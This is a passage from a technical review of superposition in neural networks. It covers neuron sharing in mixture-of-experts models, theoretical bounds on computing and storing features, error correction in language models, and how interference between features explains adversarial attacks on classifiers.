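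Probes on experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while probes on dense models, which run every neuron on every token, needed more. The gap between the two kinds of model was widest at one neuron and appeared in all four categories. Size alone doesn't explain it, because OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion on each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. Models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 per cent of its experts on each token, scored above Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25 per cent but still beat comparable dense models.

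Two choices in the design may favour the experts. Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer for each concept and, in mixture-of-experts models, the best expert in that layer. The best score is likely to be higher by chance when there are more candidates. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. This is reasonable because the expert never processes any others, but it means the router has already partly sorted the tokens before the probe is applied.

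The filtering can also upset the balance between examples and non-examples. If a fraction q of the remaining tokens are examples of the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of

2q/(1 + q).

This is 0.67 when q is 0.5 and 0.95 when q is 0.9. A neuron that carries no information about French could score well on French in an expert that receives mostly French text, unless the researchers restored the balance after filtering.

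A probe that succeeds with one neuron shows that the neuron distinguishes a concept from the chosen counterexamples, but not that it responds to nothing else. In the Pythia models, for example, the neurons for two-word phrases also responded to other things. The results therefore support the claim that experts spread each concept over fewer neurons, but give weaker support to the claim that each neuron has fewer functions.

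In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text, found the neuron that best detected each one, and checked whether the text that activated this neuron most strongly contained the phrase. It almost never did in dense models, but it did for 20.1 per cent of the phrases in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. They attribute the difference to the much larger number of neurons in such models. If they are right, lower load still reduced the sharing of neurons, but the cause was the number of neurons rather than the routing.

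Some mixture-of-experts models include shared experts, which process every token regardless of routing. Studying them could separate these explanations. If routing makes neurons more specialised, the neurons in shared experts should be about as mixed as those in a dense layer of similar size.

### Width and loss in language models

The overlap between features may also help explain why wider language models predict better. The least possible overlap between many directions in m dimensions is close to 1/√m. Squared errors depend on the squared overlap, which is about 1/m, so if interference causes most of the loss, doubling the width m should halve it.

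In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used weight decay to control how much features overlapped in a toy model. When the model represented only the most frequent features, the loss depended on how common the dropped features were. When it represented all the features with overlapping directions, the loss was close to proportional to 1/m, where m is the model dimension, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

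In four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), the part of the loss that depends on width, m, fell as 1/m raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore leaves 53 per cent of this loss, compared with the predicted 50 per cent. The exponent is close to the predicted value of 1, though it differs by about twice the stated error.

For the real models, the connection to superposition depends on the output head, the set of weights that turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature, which let them count the features and read their directions from the weights. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions, so the directions in its output head have to overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that this analysis did not measure the intermediate layers, where the features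 and their directions are unknown. It therefore provides little evidence about the neurons there. Wider models also have more neurons and more weights, which may lower the loss for reasons unrelated to overlap.

The position paper *Neural Scaling Universality* by Liu and Gore (2026) argues that overlap fixes the exponent for width at 1 across current language models, regardless of the details of their data and design. A direct test would vary the overlap in a language model at constant width, as weight decay did in the toy model.

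## Computing more functions than there are neurons

A layer needs a nonlinearity for each new result it computes from features, whereas storing features only requires keeping them readable. If a layer has twice as many functions to compute as neurons, it has to either leave some functions out or share neurons among them. Researchers call this sharing *computation in superposition*.

Sharing is harder for computation than for storage because the mixed signals go through the nonlinearity together. If a neuron receives x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the ReLU outputs 0, as it would if both features were absent. Subtracting other activations later can't recover the information lost at that neuron.

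### Absolute values on shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues gave the first trained example. Their network had to output the absolute value of each input feature, with values between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can do this for one feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

At x = −0.6, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.6. Without sharing, 100 features would therefore take 200 neurons, but the trained networks shared neurons when the features were sparse.

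The simplest way for two outputs to share a neuron is for it to compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and add the result to both. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both outputs receive 1, so the second is wrong. Some of the trained networks used unequal weights to limit this error. For example, the shared neuron could compute N = ReLU(2x₁ + ½x₂), then add ½N to the first output and 2N to the second.

| Input | N | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
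|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | ½ | ¼ | 1 |

The correct contributions are still 1, but one false contribution has shrunk to ¼ and the other has grown to 4. A second neuron that responds to x₁ but not to x₂ can cancel the 4 by subtracting 4 or more from output 2, because a ReLU at the output turns any negative result into zero. The arrangement fails when both features are active with opposite signs. With x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, N receives −1.5 and outputs 0, so output 2 is 0 instead of 1.

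### Every pairwise AND from random connections

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a network by hand to find out how far computations can share neurons. The network computes the AND of every pair of m true-or-false inputs, a task called the "universal AND". A single neuron can compute one AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so giving each pair its own neuron would take 499,500 neurons for a thousand inputs.

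In the shared solution, each neuron sums a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 for each, and has a bias of −1. It is active whenever at least two inputs in its subset are on, so its activation alone doesn't identify which inputs they are. The AND of a particular pair can be read from the average activation of all the neurons connected to both inputs. If both are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only one is on, a neuron in the group is active only if it also connects to some other active input, and few of them do.

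Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 16,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to each input with probability p = 0.05. Then about 16,000 × 0.05² = 40 neurons connect to both inputs in any given pair. With three inputs active, the average readings for "1 and 2" are as follows.

| Active inputs | Correct answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 + p = 1.05 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 0 | 2p = 0.10 |
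| 3, 4 and 5 | 0 | about 3p² = 0.0075 |

A threshold of ½ separates the true case from the false ones, although readings are noisier for pairs that share few neurons. The computational load is about 31 functions per neuron. Each neuron connects to about 50 inputs and contributes to about 1,225 different ANDs, so every neuron is extremely polysemantic. The construction also depends on a low concurrent load. If one input of the pair is on together with ten others, the false reading averages 10p = 0.5, and the threshold no longer works.

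### The guarantee at realistic sizes

Hänni and colleagues proved a much stronger result than the averages in this example. Every reading is within ε of the correct 0 or 1 whenever at most s inputs are active, apart from a negligible chance that the random connections turn out badly. Separating the true cases from the false ones with a threshold would not be enough, because the gap between them could be too small for the next layer to use.

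In the proof, p is log²m/√d for a layer of d neurons. The number of neurons that connect to a given pair is then p²d = log⁴m, whatever the width. Only a fraction p of those also connect to a given third input, and p falls as the layer gets wider. For a fixed s, the proof sketch arrives at a width of the order of

d = log⁸m / ε².

As m grows, this eventually becomes far smaller than the number of pairs, which grows as m², but only when m is very large. A million inputs form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, while log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ with logarithms to base 2, or 1.3 × 10⁹ with natural logarithms. If ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 × 10¹² neurons with base 2, which is more than the direct solution needs. With natural logarithms it gives 1.3 × 10¹¹, a saving of less than a factor of four. The formula also omits constant factors, so neither figure predicts the required width.

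For 1,000 inputs the formula is useless in either base, yet the 16,000 neurons in the example give good average readings. The mechanism can therefore save neurons at sizes where the guarantee doesn't apply usefully. The two differ partly because the guarantee covers every pair and every sparse input, while the example describes typical ones.

The inputs can also be in superposition. A single weight matrix can then read each feature approximately along its own direction and feed the readings to the same random neurons. In this case the theorem gives a width of √m/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For a million features, √m is 1,000, but the omitted factors are likely to be large here too.

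Pairwise ANDs are useful because other functions can be computed from them by addition, as in the earlier example of "exactly one of a and b". A bias of −2 instead of −1 gives three-way ANDs, and more negative biases give ANDs of more inputs. A single layer can therefore represent any small logical circuit, but the width it needs grows exponentially with the circuit's depth, because a circuit with L steps may need ANDs of up to 2ᴸ inputs.

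### Why storage is cheaper than computation

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) counted the tasks that a network might have to perform to show that computation has no such exponential advantage.

Suppose a network must compute a particular list of 1,000 ANDs, each taking a pair of inputs from a set of 1,000. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying each AND takes about 18.9 bits, and specifying the whole list takes about 18,900 bits. Networks for two different lists need different weights, so for most lists the weights must contain at least that much information. At 8 bits per weight, that is about 2,400 weights, enough to fill a 49-by-49 matrix. For a million ANDs of pairs from 10,000 inputs, the same calculation gives 3.2 million weights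 and a matrix about 1,800 neurons wide.

A thousand times as many functions thus require only about 37 times as many neurons, because a matrix with n neurons on each side has n² weights. In general, m′ functions require at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n functions. These bounds assume square weight matrices, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, but no particular activation function.

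The limit remains even if the network is allowed to make mistakes. If it may be wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, the same weights can't serve two tasks whose answers differ on more than a fraction 2ε of inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore count only tasks that differ from one another by more than this, and still find that the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. Their bound is weaker if the outputs may appear in any order.

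This argument does not apply to storing features, because the same code works whatever later layers do with them. Recording which three of a million features are active takes about 57 bits, and the layer does not need to contain a list of functions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on random directions, storing m′ sparse features may take only on the order of log m′ dimensions.

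The universal AND doesn't contradict Adler and Shavit's limit, even though its width grows more slowly than √m′. It always computes the same complete set of pairs, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. A network that uses only 1,000 of the ANDs selects them with its readout weights, which Hänni and colleagues don't count in the width of the layer. Adler and Shavit, by contrast, require the inputs, neurons and outputs all to fit within the same n dimensions.

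They also give a construction whose width, of the order of √m′ log m′, is close to their lower bound. For a million functions, ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, the construction needs about 20,000 neurons and the lower bound is about 4,500. Part of the construction assigns each output a random set of neurons, called an output channel, and sends both of that output's inputs to it. In the universal AND, each input has its own random set instead. Output channels suit inputs that take part in few functions, while a separate set for each input suits those that take part in many.

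The near-match between the bounds depends on very sparse inputs. The main construction allows only two active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies its width by a further factor of order v2ᵛ log m, and at v = 10, v2ᵛ alone exceeds 10,000. The construction therefore offers little guidance for a language model with dozens of active features per token.

### Errors across layers

In a deep network, the next layer has to compute with imperfect readings, and its results may be even less accurate. If each layer tripled the error, a reading off by 0.02 would be off by 0.54 three layers later, and a threshold of ½ could no longer separate 0 from 1.

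A network can prevent this by pushing readings back towards 0 or 1. For a single reading z, two neurons are enough:

ReLU(2z − 0.5) − ReLU(2z − 1.5).

The correction rounds a reading of 0.1 to 0 and a reading of 0.9 to 1. But a layer with more features than neurons can't give each feature two neurons of its own, so the correction must also happen in superposition. Hänni and colleagues constructed a layer that does this when the number of features is at most on the order of d^1.5, again ignoring logarithmic factors. They place one such layer after each computing layer.

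This requirement increases the width of a deep network to the order of m^(2/3)s², where s is the number of active features. For a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000, ten times the √m that a single layer needs. In return, the network can carry out a circuit with very many steps and still be correct on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Adler and Shavit's network cleans up its readings with a similar step. It averages over each output's channel, compresses the results into a fresh random code and then applies thresholds.

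In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel moved from single logical operations to whole networks, studying how to compress many small networks into one larger network. Gibson's *Ping pong computation in superposition* (2025) treats an easier case in which only one small circuit is active on each input, so no two circuits compete for the shared neurons. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, Gibson's hand-designed network makes no errors. Without that competition, however, the result does not show how well a network can correct interference between circuits.

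### ANDs in a network that has not been trained

These designs rely so heavily on random connections that an untrained network might already contain the same functions. Hänni and colleagues proved that it does, for a layer with no bias and random weights drawn from a normal distribution.

The AND of inputs 1 and 2 can be read by comparing the average activation of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign with that of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1 and only input 1 is on, both groups average 0.40, so the difference is 0. If both inputs are on, the weights reinforce each other in the same-sign group and partly cancel in the other, giving averages of 0.80 and 0.33. Dividing the difference by 0.47 gives a reading of 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs add noise, which shrinks in proportion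 to 1/√d as the layer's width d increases.

A probe can therefore find an AND that the network never learned and that no later layer uses. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why other researchers could read arbitrary "exactly one of these two" combinations from language models. Because probes can find such unused functions, evidence of computation in superposition has to come from how a network uses the functions, or from weights that training has clearly arranged to compute them.

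### One hundred ReLUs on fifty neurons

Shi and colleagues point out that none of these constructions guarantees that training would find its weights. Some small trained networks do resemble the constructions. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found patterns like output channels in the weights of two-layer networks that had learned sparse sets of pairwise ANDs. But Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found that small networks trained on the universal AND, with one input per coordinate, learned dense circuits instead of the sparse connections in the hand-built design.

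The clearest dispute is over the task mentioned earlier, computing the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features with 50 neurons. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) introduced it to test methods that split a network's weights into components. The obvious solution is to compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the other 50. An active feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of ½ × ⅓ = 1/6. Averaged over all 100 features, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The paper's network had a lower error, which suggested that it was computing more than 50 functions.

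Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended part of the task. The network places its inputs along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, adds the layer's output to them, and reads the result along the same directions. Its target for each feature is x + ReLU(x). If the directions were exactly perpendicular, the original inputs would supply the x, and the layer would only have to compute the ReLU. But they overlap slightly, so the readout for feature 1 might be x₁ + 0.03x₂. The layer then has to produce ReLU(x₁) − 0.03x₂ to reach the target. Over all features, its real task is

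y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the fixed matrix M mixes small amounts of the other inputs into each label.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on this formula so that they could vary M. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When they used random matrices instead, the loss fell as the typical size of the entries grew to about 0.03, then rose. They also took a network trained with mixed labels and continued its training with M = 0. Its loss immediately returned to the level of the obvious solution, so the mixing was part of the better way of computing the ReLUs, not just an aid to finding it during training.

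The weights were evidence of the same cause. Most of what the neurons read and wrote lay in a 50-dimensional space spanned by M's strongest directions. Weights calculated from M alone could also beat the 0.083 figure but did not match the trained network, so Bhagat and colleagues had not fully explained its solution. The figure is an imperfect comparison because it assumes labels without mixing. Still, the test with M = 0 is convincing evidence against computation in superposition in this network.

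### A loss that makes sharing worthwhile

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that a different loss leads to sharing on this task. They removed the connection that had mixed the labels, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). Training on squared error still gave the obvious solution, in which the network computes half the features and ignores the other half. Training on the fourth power of the error gave a network that computed all 100 about equally well.

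The exponent used to measure error can determine whether sharing a neuron is worthwhile. Suppose a network can either compute one of two features exactly and miss the other by 1, or share a neuron between them and miss both by 0.8. Sharing raises the total squared error from 1 to 1.28 but lowers the total fourth-power error from 1 to 0.82, because higher powers penalise a few large errors more heavily than many moderate ones.

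Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how evenly a network spreads its error by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the rest share the same error. It was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the five higher exponents they tried, from 2.5 to 8, so the fourth power is not a special case.

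They then worked out how the network shares its neurons. Each feature has a *codeword*, a set of 5 to 7 neurons that it activates, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features. Two features share only about half a neuron on average. The incoming weights fall into two clear groups, averaging about 0.34 for neurons in a feature's codeword and −0.02 for the others. When a single feature has the value 1, its codeword neurons output about 0.34 each, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. The outgoing weights almost exactly invert the incoming ones, converting the active neurons' outputs back into the value of the correct feature.

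Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used a codeword swap to test whether the set of active neurons identifies the feature. They recorded the activations that feature i produced on its codeword and placed the same values on the codeword of feature j. The network's largest output moved to j for every pair of features with codewords of equal length. This is stronger evidence than a regular pattern in the weights, because it shows that changing which neurons are active changes the function the network appears to have computed.

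Once the codewords are known, three numbers describe the network well: a weight for neurons in a codeword, a weight for neurons outside it, and an output scale. The table compares the fourth-power loss of several networks with that of the trained one.

| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords with three numbers | 1.13 |
| Best designed codewords with three numbers | 1.12 |
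| Half the features exact, constant offset for the rest | 26 |
| Half the features exact, the rest ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

The designed codewords do as well as the learned ones if they overlap little, so the particular choice of neurons seems unimportant. The remaining 12 or 13 per cent comes from finer differences in the weights. For example, neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, but this accounts for only about two thirds of the variation.

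The factors of 26 and 28 exaggerate the difference in typical error because they compare fourth powers. The fourth root of 28 is 2.3, so the typical error, measured this way, is a little under half as large with sharing as without it. The shared solution also systematically shrinks the outputs of active features, from 1 to about 0.81 for a feature with the value 1, because smaller outputs leak less into the many inactive features. The comparison uses the loss that favours sharing, so it does not show that sharing would be better on another measure.

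Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same effect of the loss in 400 small networks with four widths, two ratios of features to neurons and two levels of sparsity. They divided each network's interference under the best linear readout by the least possible for its shape. This ratio was between 19 and 32 after training on squared error and 1.0002 after training on the fourth power of the error. Random directions gave ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so the low value shows only that the network spread its capacity evenly over the features, not that training discovered an unusually efficient arrangement.

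Squared error leads networks to share dimensions when they only have to store features, as the toy models showed, but not on this computing task. Shi and colleagues caution against generalizing from this contrast, since it comes from a single kind of task. Language models train on neither loss, so the result shows that training can find computation in superposition, but not that it does so in a language model. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network also has only one layer and no error correction, which deep networks would need.

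### Failures hidden by a low average error

A low average error can make a computing layer look much better than it is. With 1,000 inputs of which three are active, only 3 of the 499,500 pairwise ANDs are true. A layer that always answered "false" would be right on 99.9994 per cent of the outputs while getting all three true ANDs wrong.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) showed that many rarely true outputs can also be hard to judge by their average in a working network. In its model, an activation stores features along random directions, and a separate threshold unit reads each pairwise AND. The paper counts the dimensions of the shared activation, not the number of units, so the neurons themselves are not short of capacity.

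One simulation had about 1.1 trillion features, with 1,024 active at a time. At least one output was wrong on 85 per cent of random draws, and the expected number of wrong outputs was 427. There is one output for each pair of features, or about 6 × 10²³ in total, so the expected fraction of wrong outputs was 7.1 × 10⁻²². Almost every pair has no active input, and these easy cases dominate the average.

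In another simulation, with far more features, none of the 4,096 random draws produced a wrong output, although the expected number of wrong outputs was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. This is possible because errors come in groups. If the reading of one inactive feature is far too high, its AND with every active feature can be wrong at once. A very rare draw can therefore contain enough errors to account for most of the expected number, and a test with a few thousand draws will probably miss it.

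The necessary activation width depends on which kind of success one requires. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for k active features out of m when the threshold is halfway between the values for one and two active inputs, and log k is much smaller than log m.

| Requirement | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| The fraction of wrong outputs approaches zero | Any number that grows faster than k |
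| All outputs are correct on a typical input | About 8k log m |
| The expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero | About 16k log m |
| All outputs are correct on every input with up to k active features | Of the order of k² log m |

Choosing a better threshold reduces the 8 and 16 to 2 and 4. The first row has no logarithm, so a low average error is almost no evidence of how many features the layer can handle reliably. The evidence for the 50-neuron network is mainly the average error for each feature, which shows that all 100 functions receive a share of the neurons, but not how often all 100 outputs are accurate together.

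### Signs of error correction in language models

If a language model computes in superposition over many layers, it should have some way to remove interference, so small disturbances to its activations should fade except along the directions of real features. Hänni and colleagues mention follow-up work that found "plateaus" in a small version of GPT-2, regions where a slight change to an activation hardly affects the output. They regard this as weak evidence of error correction, because a plateau alone does not show that the model treats feature directions differently from other directions.

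In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested for that difference in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured how far the activation near the end of the model moved. They defined the end of the plateau as the angle at which this movement crossed a set threshold. To find likely feature directions, they took the difference between the average activations for matched prompts, such as "She ran home" and "He ran home".

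The decisive comparison is between one such direction and a mixture of two. Let u and v be the amounts of the two directions in a disturbance, each in units of the amount that ends the plateau by itself. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the edge of the plateau with the curve

uᵖ + vᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, the curve is a circle, and an equal mixture of the two directions ends the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. If p is greater than 2, the mixture has to be larger to end the plateau, so the model is more sensitive to the pure directions. A response with p = 2 can single out at most as many directions as the activation has dimensions, which would be too few for features in superposition.

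Across the six models, p was about 2.3 for the directions from matched prompts. It was also above 2, but by less, for directions from a sparse autoencoder and for directions found by searching for large effects on later layers. It was about 2 for random directions and for the main directions of variation in the data. In a toy model with known features, p was above 2 along the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the measured direction rotated away from them.

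The controls make it unlikely that the result is an artifact of the method, but the effect is small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs to be only about 5 per cent larger than a pure direction to end the plateau. The result is also not specific to shared neurons, since a model that used dedicated neurons to apply a separate threshold to each of a few dozen features could respond similarly.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for error correction of whole activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They compared activations from real text with artificial ones with the same averages and correlations. Real activations usually grew moderately in length from layer to layer, while artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer in each model, this difference separated real from artificial activations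 with scores of 0.965 to 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of real activations, as if the model were moving them into regions that real text occupies. The layers also stretched the space between pairs of real activations, which keeps them apart, but not between pairs of artificial ones. Finlayson and colleagues call these regions basins, by analogy with valleys that collect water. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing the activation at a single token into a basin associated with refusals made the model refuse a harmless request.

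These experiments support error correction in a broad sense, since the models move unusual activations back towards familiar ones. Hänni and colleagues' design requires a more specific correction, which removes the interference in each feature's reading while leaving the active features intact. A basin could make a model robust to disturbances even if none of its neurons computed more than one function.

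## Many features active in one input

When many features with overlapping directions are active on the same input, the harm depends mostly on whether their interference cancels or adds up.

### Three features in a plane

The simplest case is the triangle from the colour example, where three non-negative features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. Each feature's reading is its own value minus half the sum of the other two, passed through a ReLU.

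| Active features, each with value 1 | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readout recovers a single active feature exactly, whatever its value. When two are active, it halves both values, but a better decoder could correct this if at most two features were ever active at once.

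No decoder can correct the last case, because it produces the same activation as an empty input, just as white and black shared a point in the colour example. Shi and colleagues point out that the error grows without limit as the three values increase together.

### Random directions in 1,000 dimensions

In a large layer the overlaps are smaller and less regular. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, and the overlap is as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose k other features are active, each with value 1. If the signs of their overlaps are random, their contributions partly cancel, and the typical interference is √(k/1000), compared with k/√1000 if all the overlaps have the same sign.

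| Other active features | Interference with random signs | Interference with equal signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 32 |

About 32 active features can make an absent feature look fully present if their overlaps with it all have the same sign. If the signs are random, it takes about 1,000. Fewer are enough when the active features have unusually large overlaps with the one being read. Among 10,000 random directions, the ten with the largest positive overlaps average about 0.11 each, so those ten features together would match the signal.

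The typical interference is also too optimistic a guide for a whole layer, because a few of its thousands of readings will have much larger errors. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, calculated a width that keeps all of them accurate on most inputs. Suppose d features have random directions and k of them are active, with values of at most 1. If the activation contains no other noise, the chance that any reading is wrong by ε or more is at most δ when the width m satisfies

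m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ).

With 10,000 features, an error limit of ½ and a failure chance of 1 per cent, this comes to about 116 dimensions per active feature. Ten active features need about 1,160 dimensions. A hundred would need about 11,600, which is enough to give every feature its own dimension.

The formula is conservative because it adds up the failure chances of all the readings. In simulations with up to 24 active features, Vompa found that a more exact approximation predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare. Both calculations assume that which features are active is unrelated to how the directions are arranged, but in a trained network, features that often appear together may have related directions. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), a study of errors on combinations of concepts, derives a bound in which imperfect decoding can do the most damage when the active features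 have strongly correlated directions.

### One readout for every combination

A stricter requirement is that a single linear readout should work for every possible combination of k active features, including the worst. One way to guarantee this is to keep every overlap below ε/k, so that k of them can never add up to more than ε. Random directions achieve this at a width of the order of k² log d. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that no other arrangement does much better. For a fixed ε, the width must be at least of the order of

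(k²/log k) × log(d/k).

The difference from Vompa's result matches the difference between the table's two columns. To keep √(k/m) constant, m must grow in proportion to k, but to keep k/√m constant, it must grow as k².

The lower bound is hard to prove because a readout can use directions other than the features' own, as in the French-and-code layer. The direction that reads one feature must have only a small overlap with the directions that store the others. Garg and colleagues show that if a layer is too narrow, every large group of features contains a pair for which this overlap exceeds ε/k. This produces so many such pairs that at least one reading direction must overlap this much with the storage directions of 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input that activates those k features produces an error larger than ε.

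Adding a bias and a nonlinear function to each readout makes little difference. Garg and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for on-off features when each readout only has to indicate whether its feature is present.

Sparse decoding can work at a much smaller width than a linear readout because it fits the whole activation at once. Basis pursuit, for example, takes all the lists of feature values that would produce the activation and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, it recovers every combination of k features exactly at a width on the order of k log(d/k). For a million features, raising the number active from 10 to 20 multiplies this width by about 1.9. The same change multiplies the width that suffices for a linear readout by 4, and the lower bound on the width a linear readout needs by about 2.9.

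A single layer of neurons can't compute such a decoder. Some versions work in steps, finding the strongest feature, subtracting its contribution from the activation and then looking for the next. A network could spread these steps over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement a related decoder, but the proof doesn't show that trained language models do so. How well even the best decoder works also depends on the directions, as the triangle shows.

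### Attacks that line up the interference

Interference terms should rarely all have the same sign on ordinary inputs, but someone can deliberately create an input where they do. An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. In an image, the change can be too slight for a person to see.

Suppose a layer stores 10,000 features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and an attacker can change the list of feature values by a total length of r. Changing only the target feature moves its reading by r. If the attacker instead changes every other feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, the reading moves by

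r × √(10,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 3.2r.

Each of the other features changes by only about 1 per cent of r, but all the changes push the reading the same way.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition made their toy networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of practical networks, since there are other convincing explanations.

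The toy result shows that vulnerability and overlap rise together, but a stronger test would be to predict the attacks themselves. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained linear networks to add up the evidence for several classes and choose the class with the largest total. The evidence had to pass through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The correct answer could always be recalculated from the input, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

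In this network, the best small change for turning answer j into answer k alters each input in proportion to

v · (w_k − w_j),

where v is the input's direction in the narrow layer and the w's are the directions that read the two classes. Evidence for unrelated classes therefore changes too, whenever its direction overlaps with this difference. Stevinson and colleagues compared the formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the network's error. The cosine similarity between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions it was about zero. Close agreement is unsurprising in a linear network, where the attack method follows nearly the same formula.

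The geometry also explains why attacks transfer, meaning that a change designed for one network fools another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starts and tested each one's attacks on others. The share of attacks that transferred was 5 per cent when the evidence for different classes was independent, 33 per cent when classes were correlated in pairs, and 98 per cent when a single pattern of correlations linked all the classes. Stronger correlations allowed fewer arrangements of the directions, so separately trained networks ended up with nearly the same one. Their arrangements could still differ by a rotation, but a rotation does not change the best attack.

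When the layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The task partly explains this, since a linear network with enough dimensions can add up the evidence exactly and leave no error to exploit. A more specific test kept one class perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class, as the interference account predicts.

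### Image classifiers

Image classifiers are a harder test because many nonlinear layers lie between the pixels and the class scores. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers and measured how much each attack changed every class's score. They compared these changes with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between the output directions, excluding the original and target classes because any successful attack has to change their scores. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

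With ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual patterns fell from 0.89 in a layer of 2 dimensions to 0.16 in a layer of 10. With 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100. Strong weight decay also raised the correlation, even without a narrow layer, because it made the activations vary along fewer directions. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

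These results are good evidence that attacks on crowded output layers exploit interference between classes. They do not show that interference is the only cause of vulnerability, since attacks on the image classifiers still succeeded when there were as many dimensions as classes. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The features in their main results are the output classes, whose directions are known, so those results do not show what happens in the middle layers.

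### Training against attacks

If interference makes a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks, training it on attacked inputs should reduce the interference. Elhage and colleagues found that this training did reduce superposition in a toy network, but removing it completely required attack vectors 80 per cent as long as the average input vector.

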